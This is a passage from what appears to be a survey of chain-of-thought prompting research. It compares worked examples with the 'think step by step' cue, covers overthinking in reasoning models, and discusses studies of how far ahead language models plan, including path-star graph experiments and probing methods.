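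The task with exceptions is the clearest example of a sensible step misleading the model. The model had to learn labels for ten vehicles, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. Without written steps, GPT-4o memorised the individual vehicles and soon made no errors. With them, it kept looking for a general rule and stayed at about eight out of ten, even though the right answers were already in its context. A prompt that firmly told it to match the plates removed the difference, so the errors came from the approach it chose to write down.

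On the other three tasks, the models did not share people's limits. People forget details of the apartments, for instance, while a model can reread them all and add up the advantages. Human difficulty is therefore a rough but useful guide to when written steps raise the error rate. Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples from the comparisons that Sprague and colleagues had collected, and none showed as large an average drop as Liu's six tasks.

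### Reasoning past the right answer

A further risk is that reasoning models can continue long after they have enough to answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the chain and then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes one possible explanation, that errors accumulate at a rate that depends on how hard each step is. On this account, the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. The paper itself proposes that a model's limited capacity to attend to earlier text also plays a part.

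The link between long chains and wrong answers, seen earlier with DeepSeek-R1, does not by itself show that length causes errors. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) tested models on questions that require several linked facts. It found overthinking in 36.7% to 61.7% of cases, depending on the model, and attributes much of the models' failure to overthinking, but its evidence has the same weakness.

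Stopping the same chain at different points is a better test. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested six reasoning models this way, prompting each for an answer at intermediate points. Final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its peak. Most later steps changed nothing, but those that did were harmful more often than the early ones. The loss is partly due to hindsight, because it is measured against the best stopping point, which nobody knows in advance.

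*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) gives examples in which a model finds the correct answer, then abandons it after coming across conflicting information or making a faulty inference. The ability to correct errors, which helps so much in the formula above, does harm when the model changes an answer that was right. Adding wrong options to a multiple-choice question also made models write more, almost in direct proportion to the number added.

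The effect also depends on the kind of question. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extra thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means when the literal reading is wrong, but hurt on some trick questions about wording and physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) looked at questions about what people in a story believe. Long deliberation was associated with failure, and limiting thinking tokens helped, which is stronger evidence than the association alone that the length itself was part of the problem.

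*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) needed specially built tasks to make accuracy fall with longer reasoning, because accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests. Longer reasoning can still help on hard problems. According to *Exstill* (2026), GLM-5.3, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 31.4% on Z.ai's coding test with about 50,000 tokens per task and 34.5% with about 75,000. Models can also fail by stopping too early. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites a finding that wrong responses contained 418% more switches between lines of thought than right ones, as models dropped promising ideas before following them through.

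## Worked examples compared with the cue "think step by step"

Worked examples and the cue both get a model to write steps, but eight worked examples show how to solve eight problems, while "Let's think step by step" contains nothing about any problem. If worked examples teach the model a method, they should do much better than the cue, and examples with bad reasoning should make the model reason badly. If they only draw out a method the model learned in training, the cue should do nearly as well, and the reasoning in the examples should matter little.

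If a prompt can teach a method, a few examples of a search might be enough to make an ordinary model plan by searching. Otherwise, the model has to learn to search in training.

### The comparison in 2022

Kojima and colleagues tested the cue on 12 sets of questions, mostly with an InstructGPT model called text-davinci-002. On GSM8K and MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic word problems, they compared it with the worked examples that Wei and colleagues had written:

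| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, no examples | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Direct answering, eight examples | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Cue | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Two worked examples | 84.8% | 41.3% |
| Eight worked examples | 93.0% | 48.7% |
| Eight worked examples, with the cue before each solution | 92.8% | 51.5% |

Eight examples without steps show the model what kind of question and answer to expect, so they make a fair baseline for measuring what the steps add. On GSM8K, the cue gave about three-quarters of the gain that eight worked examples gave:

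$$\frac{\text{cue} - \text{direct}}{\text{worked examples} - \text{direct}} = \frac{40.7 - 15.6}{48.7 - 15.6} \approx 0.76$$

The share on MultiArith is also 76%. Most of the benefit of worked examples therefore did not depend on their content, although they still beat the cue by 8 points on GSM8K and 14 on MultiArith.

The two prompts also led to different mistakes. With the cue, the model tended to keep writing after it had reached the right answer, and sometimes changed it to a wrong one. In other cases it only rephrased the question. With worked examples, it tended to fail when a step combined three numbers, as in (3 + 2) × 4. A worked example shows the model where a solution ends, which may be why it was mainly with the cue that the model continued past the right answer.

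On the other sets of questions, the cue's effect varied widely:

| Task | Direct answering | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice algebra | 22.4% | 33.5% |
| SVAMP | 58.8% | 62.1% |
| Easy addition and subtraction | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| Questions about dates | 49.3% | 67.5% |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | 31.3% | 52.4% |
| Last letters of four words | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Tracking a coin through four possible flips | 12.8% | 91.4% |
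| Yes-or-no commonsense questions | 12.7% | 54.8% |

The cue helped less than the last two gains suggest. Guessing gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right, so scores near 13% suggest that the model often gave no usable answer. When Kojima and colleagues changed the final prompt to "The answer is", direct answering rose to 53.8% on the coin flips and 54.3% on the commonsense questions. With the cue, accuracy was then 87.8% and 52.3%, so the cue still helped a great deal with the coin flips but no longer helped with the commonsense questions. It had also lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice commonsense questions.

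### The wording of the cue

Kojima and colleagues placed the cue at the start of the model's answer, so the model continued the sentence as if it had written it. They tried 16 openings on MultiArith, including these:

| Opening | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3% |
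| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |

"First," did almost as well as the best cue even though it isn't an instruction, presumably because a text that begins this way usually goes on to list steps. Openings unrelated to reasoning left accuracy near or below the 17.7% of direct answering. This fits the idea that the cue draws out a kind of text the model can already write. But removing "step by step" from the cue also lowered accuracy by 21 points, so any comparison between "the cue" and worked examples depends on which cue the researchers chose.

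Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, used a language model to search for better cues. In each round, the model read a few sample problems and a list of earlier cues, ordered from worst to best, with their accuracy on some training problems. It then proposed up to eight new cues, which a program scored and added to the list. The researchers tested the resulting cues on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, a successor to PaLM. PaLM 2-L scored 34.0% without a cue and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step". The best new cue, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", reached 80.2%, and "Break this down" reached 79.9%. A longer version of the standard cue, which tells the model to go step by step to be sure of the right answer, reached only 58.8%.

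The best of these cues, a three-word phrase that describes no method, did about as well as few-shot chain of thought on the same model. This suggests that part of the advantage of worked examples in 2022 came from comparing them with a mediocre cue. However, the search needed training problems with known answers, which an ordinary user of the cue does not have.

### Examples that the model writes itself

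Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used the cue to produce the worked examples in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*. Their method, Auto-CoT, groups similar questions and picks a typical one from each group. The model solves these with the cue, and the solutions become the worked examples for the other questions. The method favours short questions with short solutions, because wrong solutions are often long.

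On ten sets of questions, GPT-3 did at least as well with Auto-CoT's examples as with ones written by people. The examples cannot have taught it an unfamiliar method, because the model wrote them itself. But *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* later reported that, on six sets of arithmetic problems, a newer version of GPT-3 averaged 75.9% with Auto-CoT's examples and 77.6% with hand-written ones.

Auto-CoT sorts the questions into groups because a simpler approach had failed. Zhang and colleagues first gave the model the eight questions most similar to each new one, again with solutions produced by the cue. The model answered 82.8% of MultiArith problems correctly, compared with 86.2% when they picked the eight questions at random.

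In one problem where similar examples misled the model, a chef has to cook 15 potatoes, has already cooked 8, and needs 9 minutes for each. The question is how long the rest will take, and the answer is 7 × 9 = 63 minutes. The similar examples were also about chefs and potatoes, but their solutions gave the time for all the potatoes instead of the rest. The model made the same mistake and answered 135. With unrelated examples, it answered 63. Of the 128 MultiArith questions the model got wrong with the cue alone, it still got 60 wrong with similar examples, but only 33 with random ones.

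A model can therefore learn more than a format from an example, at least when the example closely resembles the question. This helps when the examples have correct solutions written by people. On multiple-choice algebra, accuracy was 39.7% with similar examples of this kind, 36.2% with random ones and 33.5% with the cue.

Worked examples can also differ too much from the question. Kojima and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 worked examples of multiple-choice commonsense questions and then tested it on arithmetic. On MultiArith, it scored 27.0%, not much better than direct answering and far below the 78.7% it scored with the cue. On multiple-choice algebra, the same examples gave 31.9%, nearly as good as the cue. The examples covered a different subject from both tests, but they had the same form of answer as the algebra questions. Kojima and colleagues took this as a sign that models use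 examples mostly to infer the format. The cue also has a practical advantage, since nobody has to rewrite it for each new kind of question.

### Asking for a plan first

Some methods add instructions to the cue instead of examples. The basic Plan-and-Solve prompt asks the model to devise a plan and then carry it out. A longer version by Wang and colleagues also tells it to pick out the relevant variables with their values, work out intermediate results, and pay attention to calculation and common sense. They compared the prompts on text-davinci-003, a successor to Kojima's main model:

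| Prompt | GSM8K | Average of six arithmetic sets |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 56.4% | 70.4% |
| Plan, then solve | 58.2% | 72.9% |
| Plan, then solve, with the extra instructions | 59.3% | 76.7% |
| Hand-written worked examples | 58.4% | 77.6% |

With the longer instruction, the model did almost as well as with worked examples. This comparison slightly favors the instruction, because the researchers tried several wordings on the test questions and reported the best one. Asking for a plan seems to have been important, since an instruction to extract the variables first and then solve the problem step by step, with no mention of a plan, lowered the GSM8K score to 50.5%.

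In a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, the longer instruction reduced the number of solutions with a missing step from 12 to 7 and the number with a miscalculation from 7 to 5. But 27 solutions were based on a misunderstanding of the problem, the same number as with the plain cue. An outline can keep the model from skipping a step, but it does not help when the outline itself is based on a misreading of the question.

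Wang and colleagues found a plan in 90 of 100 responses to the basic prompt and took this as a sign of strong planning abilities. Under the stricter definition of planning, this is weak evidence because the plans are outlines of calculations.

Outside arithmetic, worked examples had a clearer advantage on multiple-choice commonsense questions, with 78.3% accuracy compared with 71.9% for the longer instruction and 65.2% for the cue. On joining last letters, however, the longer instruction did best, with 75.2% compared with 70.6% for worked examples and 64.8% for the cue.

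Least-to-most prompting separates the outline from the solution more strictly. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the model first breaks a complex problem into smaller ones and then solves them in sequence. For the question of how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire, the smaller problems would be how many inches there are in 4 feet and how many 6-inch pieces fit into that length. This settles the order of the work in advance, but the method does not by itself include a way to compare breakdowns or to return to the first stage if one proves useless.

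### Examples with faulty reasoning

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) directly tested whether models learn to reason from worked examples by giving text-davinci-002 examples with bad reasoning. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. A correct solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The faulty version calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 10 and 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6, so it still reaches the right answer of 39.

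The researchers also damaged correct examples in other ways, by scrambling the order of the numbers or sentences or by replacing them with unrelated ones. They tested each version on 800 problems from GSM8K:

| Steps in the worked examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4% |
| Correct | 48.5% |
| Faulty reasoning | 39.5% |
| Numbers in the wrong order | 35.8% |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 25.8% |
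| Unrelated numbers | 27.5% |
| Sentences about an unrelated subject | 32.8% |
| Unrelated numbers and sentences | 11.0% |

After reading faulty examples, the model usually did not copy their faults. When its answer was right, its steps were almost always sound. Wang and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show the model that its output should be a series of relevant steps in a sensible order, and that its ability to reason comes from its earlier training. In line with this, none of the changes had much effect on Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained on step-by-step solutions to this kind of problem.

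They summarise the main result by saying that faulty examples keep 80–90% of the performance of correct ones. On GSM8K the figure is 39.5 ÷ 48.5, or 81%, but this gives the examples credit for problems that the model could solve without any steps. Subtracting that baseline, as for the cue, gives a smaller share:

$$\frac{39.5 - 15.4}{48.5 - 15.4} \approx 0.73$$

This is close to the cue's 76%. The same model's absolute scores were also close, at 39.5% with faulty examples and 40.7% with the cue. The two experiments used slightly different samples and prompts, but together they suggest that about three-quarters of the benefit of worked examples comes from getting the model to write steps at all, and the rest from sound reasoning in the examples.

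Wang and colleagues are more sceptical about that last quarter. They see no strong connection between the validity of the examples and the quality of the output, partly because the model solved 62 problems with faulty examples that it got wrong with correct ones. But the reverse was true of 134 problems, and a ratio of more than two to one is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy falls dramatically when the questions, steps and answers in the examples do not fit together, which seems to contradict the earlier result. The two results can both be true if the kind of mistake matters. The faulty solutions about Leah still used the numbers and chocolates from her question. When Wang and colleagues replaced both the numbers and the subject, accuracy dropped below that of direct answering, and in 15 of the 20 responses they read, the model itself had written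 about something unrelated to the question.

Mistakes in worked examples can help if the prompt labels them as wrong. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo four worked examples, each with both a correct explanation and an incorrect one labelled as wrong. They produced the incorrect explanations automatically by shuffling the numbers or names in the correct ones. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.2% with ordinary worked examples to 79.0%. On SVAMP, where ordinary worked examples had done slightly worse than direct answering, it rose from 67.2% to 81.6%.

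Chia and colleagues attribute the gain to the model learning which mistakes to avoid, but one of their earlier trials casts some doubt on this. They tried five kinds of wrong explanation, and the one that helped most on GSM8K, with 80.2%, was about an entirely different subject from the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo was unlikely to make that mistake anyway, so the benefit may have come from something more general, such as a stronger signal that correctness mattered.

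### The reversal in newer models

Worked examples did better in the first version of the comparison, but the cue usually does better with recent models on mathematics problems. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested open models from several companies, including Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. They used GSM8K and MATH, a set of 5,000 problems from high-school competitions. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so the experiment compared the cue alone with the cue plus worked examples.

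Cheng and colleagues found that the cue alone scored higher on GSM8K than worked examples when they changed the scoring software to read the answer that the model had put in a box. The standard software took the last number in the response, even if the model had written more after the box. In one case, the model correctly put 6 in the box, but the software marked it wrong because it used a 12 from elsewhere. Worked examples had seemed to help under the standard software because they led models to finish in the format it required, which raised the score without improving the reasoning.

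They confirmed this by gradually removing the content of the examples while keeping the original scoring. Accuracy fell when they replaced the questions with "xxx", and fell further when they also replaced the solutions. The closing phrase "So the answer is" still helped. When they removed that too, accuracy returned to the uncorrected score for the cue alone.

Better examples did not change the outcome. The researchers tried seven ways of choosing examples, such as picking the most complex or the most varied. The few that beat the cue on GSM8K did so by only about 0.2 points, and almost all of them did worse than the cue on MATH. Examples written by DeepSeek-R1 include checks and reconsidered steps, but ordinary models shown these examples did not start doing the same. This is evidence against the idea that a model can be taught to search by showing it a few searches.

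Cheng and colleagues argue that strong models largely ignore the examples. Replacing half the words in them with "XXX" made little difference to the largest Qwen2.5 model. But one of their own results suggests that "ignore" is too strong. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same accuracy with and without examples, but many of its mistakes were different. It got 91 problems wrong both ways, 92 only without examples, and 91 only with them. The model always chose the most probable token, so if it had ignored the examples, the mistakes should have been nearly the same. The examples seem to have changed its reasoning in ways that helped and hurt about equally often.

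Weaker models did benefit from worked examples even with the corrected scoring, including the smallest Llama 3.2 model and the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. Cheng and colleagues compare them to students who need worked examples until they have learned the method. On this account, the 2022 results and the newer ones do not conflict, because worked examples can help a model with steps it cannot yet produce reliably.

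Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, give exact figures for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mathstral is specialised in mathematics, while Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 are general models. The examples were human-written solutions from GSM8K's training set, and the table shows the best score with 1 to 16 of them:

| What the model gets besides the question | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
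|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| Cue | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Human-written worked examples | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Worked examples the model wrote with the cue | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

For Mathstral, human-written examples were much worse than no prompting. Pushkin and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Examples lead the model to write steps, but they also push it to copy someone else's style and format. A model that already writes steps gains little from the guidance but is still distracted. The last row supports this, because examples in the model's own style removed almost all of the loss for Mathstral and beat the cue for the other two models.

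Their results also show how much scoring can distort this comparison. They scored the same responses twice, first with a program that looked for the answer in the format of the examples, and then by asking the model to state its final answer as a number. With one example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% by the first method and 86.9% by the second. With 16 examples, it scored 81.1% and 84.5%. The added examples had only taught the model where to put the answer, and its actual accuracy had fallen slightly, although the first method makes it look as if they taught it arithmetic.

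The gap between the cue and worked examples has therefore narrowed and then reversed on arithmetic:

| Study | Model | Task | Cue | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kojima and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 78.7% | 93.0% |
| Kojima and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 40.7% | 48.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* | text-davinci-003 | GSM8K | 56.4% | 58.4% |
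| Wang and colleagues, *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* | text-davinci-003 | Multiple-choice commonsense | 65.2% | 78.3% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B and 72B | MATH | Higher in nearly all tests | Lower in nearly all tests |
| Pushkin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 81.4% | 80.3% |
| Pushkin and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Pushkin and colleagues | Mathstral 7B | GSM8K | 86.1% | 74.2% |

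All the evidence for the reversal comes from mathematics, where recent models have been trained extensively to write out solutions. Worked examples may still help when a task needs a procedure that training has not covered. The few results on search are mixed. Examples of depth-first search gave no clear gain on the PrOntoQA puzzles but helped with the Game of 24.

### What the cue is worth now

The cue has lost value for the same reason as worked examples. In the tests by Pushkin and colleagues, it added only 2.3 points over the bare question for Mathstral and Qwen2.5, because both already wrote out their steps. It added 14.1 points for Llama 3.1, which sometimes stated an answer first. On a problem about mixing drinks, Llama began by answering 16 litres, then calculated the correct answer of 15, but still concluded that the answer was 16. A cue that puts the steps first can prevent this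 error.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Meincke and colleagues compared the cue with a prompt that asked for the answer directly. That prompt discourages steps that many models would otherwise write, so the measured gain is larger than what a user would get by adding the cue to a normal question. In *QuantumBench* (2025), a set of problems from quantum science, the cue raised accuracy for many of the ten ordinary models tested, but usually slightly and at a higher cost.

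For reasoning models, the cue already makes little difference to accuracy, and OpenAI advises against using it. Pushkin and colleagues expect that as models improve, they will do best when left to reason in their own way, without even a cue.

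## How far ahead a model looks before it writes

A prompt can get a model to write out steps, but the model must choose the first step before it has written any of the others. Whether it chooses well depends on how much it has already worked out internally. This raises the questions of whether a model that writes one token at a time can represent a plan at all, and whether training leads it to do so.

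A next-token predictor can in principle represent any plan, because the right next-token probabilities would reproduce the output of any planner. Bachmann and Nagarajan consider this argument from the chain rule of probability the most tempting defence of next-token prediction. However, it does not show that a model can learn those probabilities from examples. They argue that ordinary training can fail to teach them, even on a problem that is very easy when solved from the correct end.

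### A path that is easy to find backwards

Their problem uses a path-star graph, which has a central node and several arms, each a chain of one-way links leading outwards. The prompt lists the links in random order and names the start, which is the central node, and the goal, which is the end of one arm. The model has to write the path between them. Here is a small example with three arms, in which the start is 40 and the goal is 77:

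| Arm | Nodes |
|---|---|
| A | 40 → 12 → 63 → 8 |
| B | 40 → 55 → 31 → 77 |
| C | 40 → 29 → 90 → 16 |

The model receives these arms as a shuffled list: 31→77, 40→29, 12→63, 40→55, 90→16, 55→31, 40→12, 63→8, 29→90. The correct answer is 40, 55, 31, 77.

A solver starting from 40 has to choose among 12, 29 and 55, and can find the right one only by following each arm to its end. Working backwards from 77 involves no choice, because only 31 leads to 77, only 55 leads to 31, and only 40 leads to 55. A model that made these look-ups internally could then write the path in forward order.

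### What revealed answers teach

In ordinary training, the model predicts each token of the correct answer while it can see all the correct tokens before it. Researchers call this teacher forcing. If x is the question and r₁ to r_L are the tokens of the correct answer, training adjusts the parameters θ to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(r_i \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

averaged over the training examples. The tokens after the bar come from the correct answer, whatever the model would have written itself. In the path-star graph, this gives most of the answer away:

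| Revealed so far | Token to predict | Easy way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55 | None, because links lead from 40 to 12, 29 and 55 |
| 40, 55 | 31 | Find the only link that starts at 55 and copy its end |
| 40, 55, 31 | 77 | Find the only link that starts at 31 and copy its end |

Copying the end of a link is simple, and a model learns it quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues.

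Once the model can copy, it can learn only from the first choice, 55. To predict 55 properly, it has to find 31 from 77 and then 55 from 31. The training answer includes 31, but the model already predicts that token correctly by copying, so it no longer trains the model to search backwards. So the model has to learn the whole chain of look-ups from a single token.

That is hard because a partly correct procedure earns no credit. If one look-up is wrong, the next ones start from the wrong node, and the result is no better than a guess. Suppose the model could use any of 10 operations for each look-up. An arm of 4 nodes takes 3 look-ups, which gives 10³ or 1,000 combinations, while an arm of 19 nodes takes 18 and gives 10¹⁸. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove a similar exponential bound under some assumptions. The assumptions matter because a model that already tended to repeat the same operation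 would have only 10 candidates to try, however long the arm.

### Accuracy at the level of guessing

They trained several models on 200,000 graphs of each shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape, with node numbers drawn at random from 0 to 99. The table shows results for GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model already trained on ordinary text. For the last column, they trained it to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start.

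| Arms | Nodes per arm | Guessing an arm | Path written forwards | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 19 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 4 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 4 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% |

When it wrote forwards, the model did no better than picking an arm at random. Neither did a small transformer trained from scratch or Mamba, a different type of neural network, so the transformer design did not cause the failure. The backward results show that the model could easily learn the look-ups when each was a separate step.

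Two further tests support the explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave GPT-2 Large a randomly chosen first node, it followed that arm to the end at least 99.7% of the time, even if the arm did not lead to the goal. (The exception was the graph with 20 arms, where the models had trouble even fitting the training examples.) They also removed the rest of the path from the training answers, so that the model had to learn only the first node, but its accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. Copying therefore does harm by using up the later tokens, which could have served as intermediate results, rather than by distracting the model from an otherwise easy first choice.

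### Why going back does not help

Checking and backtracking can help when small errors build up over a long text. On the path-star graph, however, the model goes wrong at its first choice and makes hardly any mistakes afterwards. When researchers gave a small transformer the correct first node, it could follow arms of about 40 nodes with almost no loss of accuracy. Backtracking lets such a model choose the first node again but doesn't give it a better basis for the choice.

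A checking program could still solve this puzzle by making the model try the five arms one by one until it reaches the goal. But the program would be making the choice, and the model would only be copying links. If a problem had ten such choices in a row, and the program could check only the finished path, it might have to try up to 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations. Backtracking can recover a plan that a model failed to carry out only if the model had learned that plan.

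A chain of thought can avoid the difficulty if it starts at the goal. A model that first writes 77, 31, 55, 40 can then copy the path in the right order, and every token it writes is easy to predict. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest training on such steps but doubt that anyone could supply them for less structured tasks. Their example is a story in which a friend turns against the hero and is later revealed to have been a double agent. The writer has to decide on the secret before describing the betrayal, although the reader learns the secret later. They conjecture that a model trained only on finished stories would invent the betrayal first and then force an explanation onto it, but they did not test this.

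Reinforcement learning is also different, because the model does not see a correct answer as it writes. If it is allowed to write before answering, it can try working backwards by chance and be rewarded for it. The path-star result is therefore a stronger objection to training on finished solutions than to the way developers now train reasoning models.

### Training a model to look ahead

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the revealed answer. They replaced its tokens with identical placeholders, so the model had to predict the whole path from the question alone:

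$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(r_i \mid x, \square, \dots, \square)$$

GPT-2 Large then solved 99.9% of the graphs with 2 arms, 99.0% with 5 and 97.8% with 10, when each arm had 4 nodes. During training it learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it had found the backward solution. It must also have worked out the rest of the path internally before it could produce the first node. But the method is hard to learn from. GPT-2 Large solved none of the graphs with 20 arms or with arms of 19 nodes. Of the models trained from scratch, only the small transformer succeeded, and only on the easiest graph.

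Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, changed the training text instead. In half the examples, they inserted a later part of the answer, between special markers, just before the difficult choice. The answer to the example above might become "40, (coming later: 31), 55, 31, 77". The model now has to predict 31 before it has seen 55, so it cannot find 31 by copying forwards. Once it has written 31, finding 55 takes only one more look-up.

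The model tested was Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. With ordinary training, its answers were no better than guesses. After training with inserted goals, it solved all the graphs with 2, 5 or 20 arms of 4 nodes each, even when it wrote only the path. On graphs with two arms of 9 nodes, it stayed near 50% when it wrote only the path, but reached 91% when it first wrote a goal of its own. That result depended on training with goals from varying points along the path, since a version trained with goals from one fixed place reached only 57%.

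The method also helped the model find the groups of nodes in a graph that can all reach one another, a task with many separate choices. For graphs of 15 nodes, accuracy rose from 27% to 51% when the model wrote its own goals. The results for stories were less clear. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new model's stories 76.5% of the time when the task was to reach a given later sentence, but only 40.4% of the time when the models wrote freely.

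One of Thankaraj and colleagues' comparisons also limits the original finding. Llama 3.2 3B, a larger model, solved the graphs with 2 and 5 short arms perfectly after ordinary training, but it still guessed on graphs with 20 arms and on graphs with longer arms. So revealed answers do not always prevent a model from learning to look ahead, but they did on some graphs for every model tested.

Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, built the lookahead into the model's computation. Normally, a model turns its final internal state into a token and reads that token back in. In their method, the model feeds the internal state itself back in, several times over, before it commits to a token. Let hⱼ be the internal state after j of these steps, x₁ to xᵢ the text so far, and τ the number of steps. Training maximises

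$$\sum_{j=1}^{\tau} \log p(x_{i+j} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i, h_1, \dots, h_\tau)$$

where the model reads its prediction of xᵢ₊ⱼ from position j. Each state therefore has to anticipate one particular future token. The states can also draw on one another in both directions, so a later prediction can correct an earlier one. In Sudoku, for instance, the first empty cell might allow either 1 or 3, while a later cell in the same row allows only 3. Looking ahead to that cell shows that the first one must be 1.

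Noci and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from scratch. They compared the method with ordinary training and with blank filler tokens, which give extra computation without any lookahead:

| Task | Ordinary training | Filler tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| Sudoku, 9 × 9 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Which of two nodes can be reached | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
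| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The gain on mazes is about 6 of the 200 test mazes, which could be chance. On the full-sized Sudoku, filler tokens made no difference, so the gain there must come from training the extra states to predict later cells. More layers could not replace the lookahead either, since an ordinary transformer with 32 layers solved only 80% of the small Sudokus.

All these remedies work best on puzzles with a single correct answer, using a model trained specially for such puzzles. When Noci and colleagues added their method to two existing language models, Olmo 2 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the results on mathematics and logic were mixed and overall no better than with ordinary training. The models seemed to struggle to learn to look ahead after having been trained without it.

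### Reading the answer before the model writes it

Puzzle experiments show what training can produce, but not how far ahead an existing language model looks. To measure that, researchers train probes, which are small networks that predict something about the coming text from a model's internal states. If a probe can predict the final answer from the states halfway through a chain of thought, those states already contain some information about it.

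In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a probing method called Tele-Lens on 12 tasks, from commonsense questions to competition mathematics. They tested Qwen3-32B, an open model that can write long chains of thought, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The smaller model wrote much shorter and more direct chains, so the researchers expected it to show planning more clearly. At every token of a chain, they used probes to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning.

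In their version of parity, the model has to say whether a given digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. The models went through the sequence digit by digit, and the table shows how much probability the probe gave to the correct answer after each of the last digits:

| Point in the chain | Task-trained model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-to-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
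| After the second-to-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Guessing would give 0.5. After the second-to-last digit, only one digit remains, and it is in the prompt. Looking one step ahead would therefore be enough to find the answer, but the probe did not detect it. A probe can miss information that a model stores in an unusual form, but this one detected the answer easily one step later. The task-trained model had been trained on parity, so unfamiliarity with the task does not explain the result.

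The same thing happened on another task, where links form either one large loop or two smaller ones and the model has to decide whether two nodes are in the same loop. The answer became readable only once the chain had traced a complete path or loop. Both models did little better than chance on these two tasks when they had to answer directly, so they seem to have needed the written steps to work out the answer.

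On easier tasks, probes could predict the answer much sooner. For commonsense questions and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they did clearly better than chance within the first few tokens of the chain. But on almost all the tasks, these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when asked directly. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal reflects a rough impression of the answer rather than a worked-out plan.

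The impression is good enough to help decide when the model can skip its chain of thought. The researchers had the model answer at once when the impression was strong. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped 16.2% of its chains on the commonsense questions, 12.4% on MMLU and none on parity. Average accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

Results from the other probes also suggested a short horizon. For the task-trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy then declined. It could predict further ahead only on tasks such as parity, where the chain follows a fixed pattern. Predictions of the chain's total length were unreliable on most tasks. They were reliable on parity, but longer sequences produce longer chains there, so a probe only needs to detect the length of the question.

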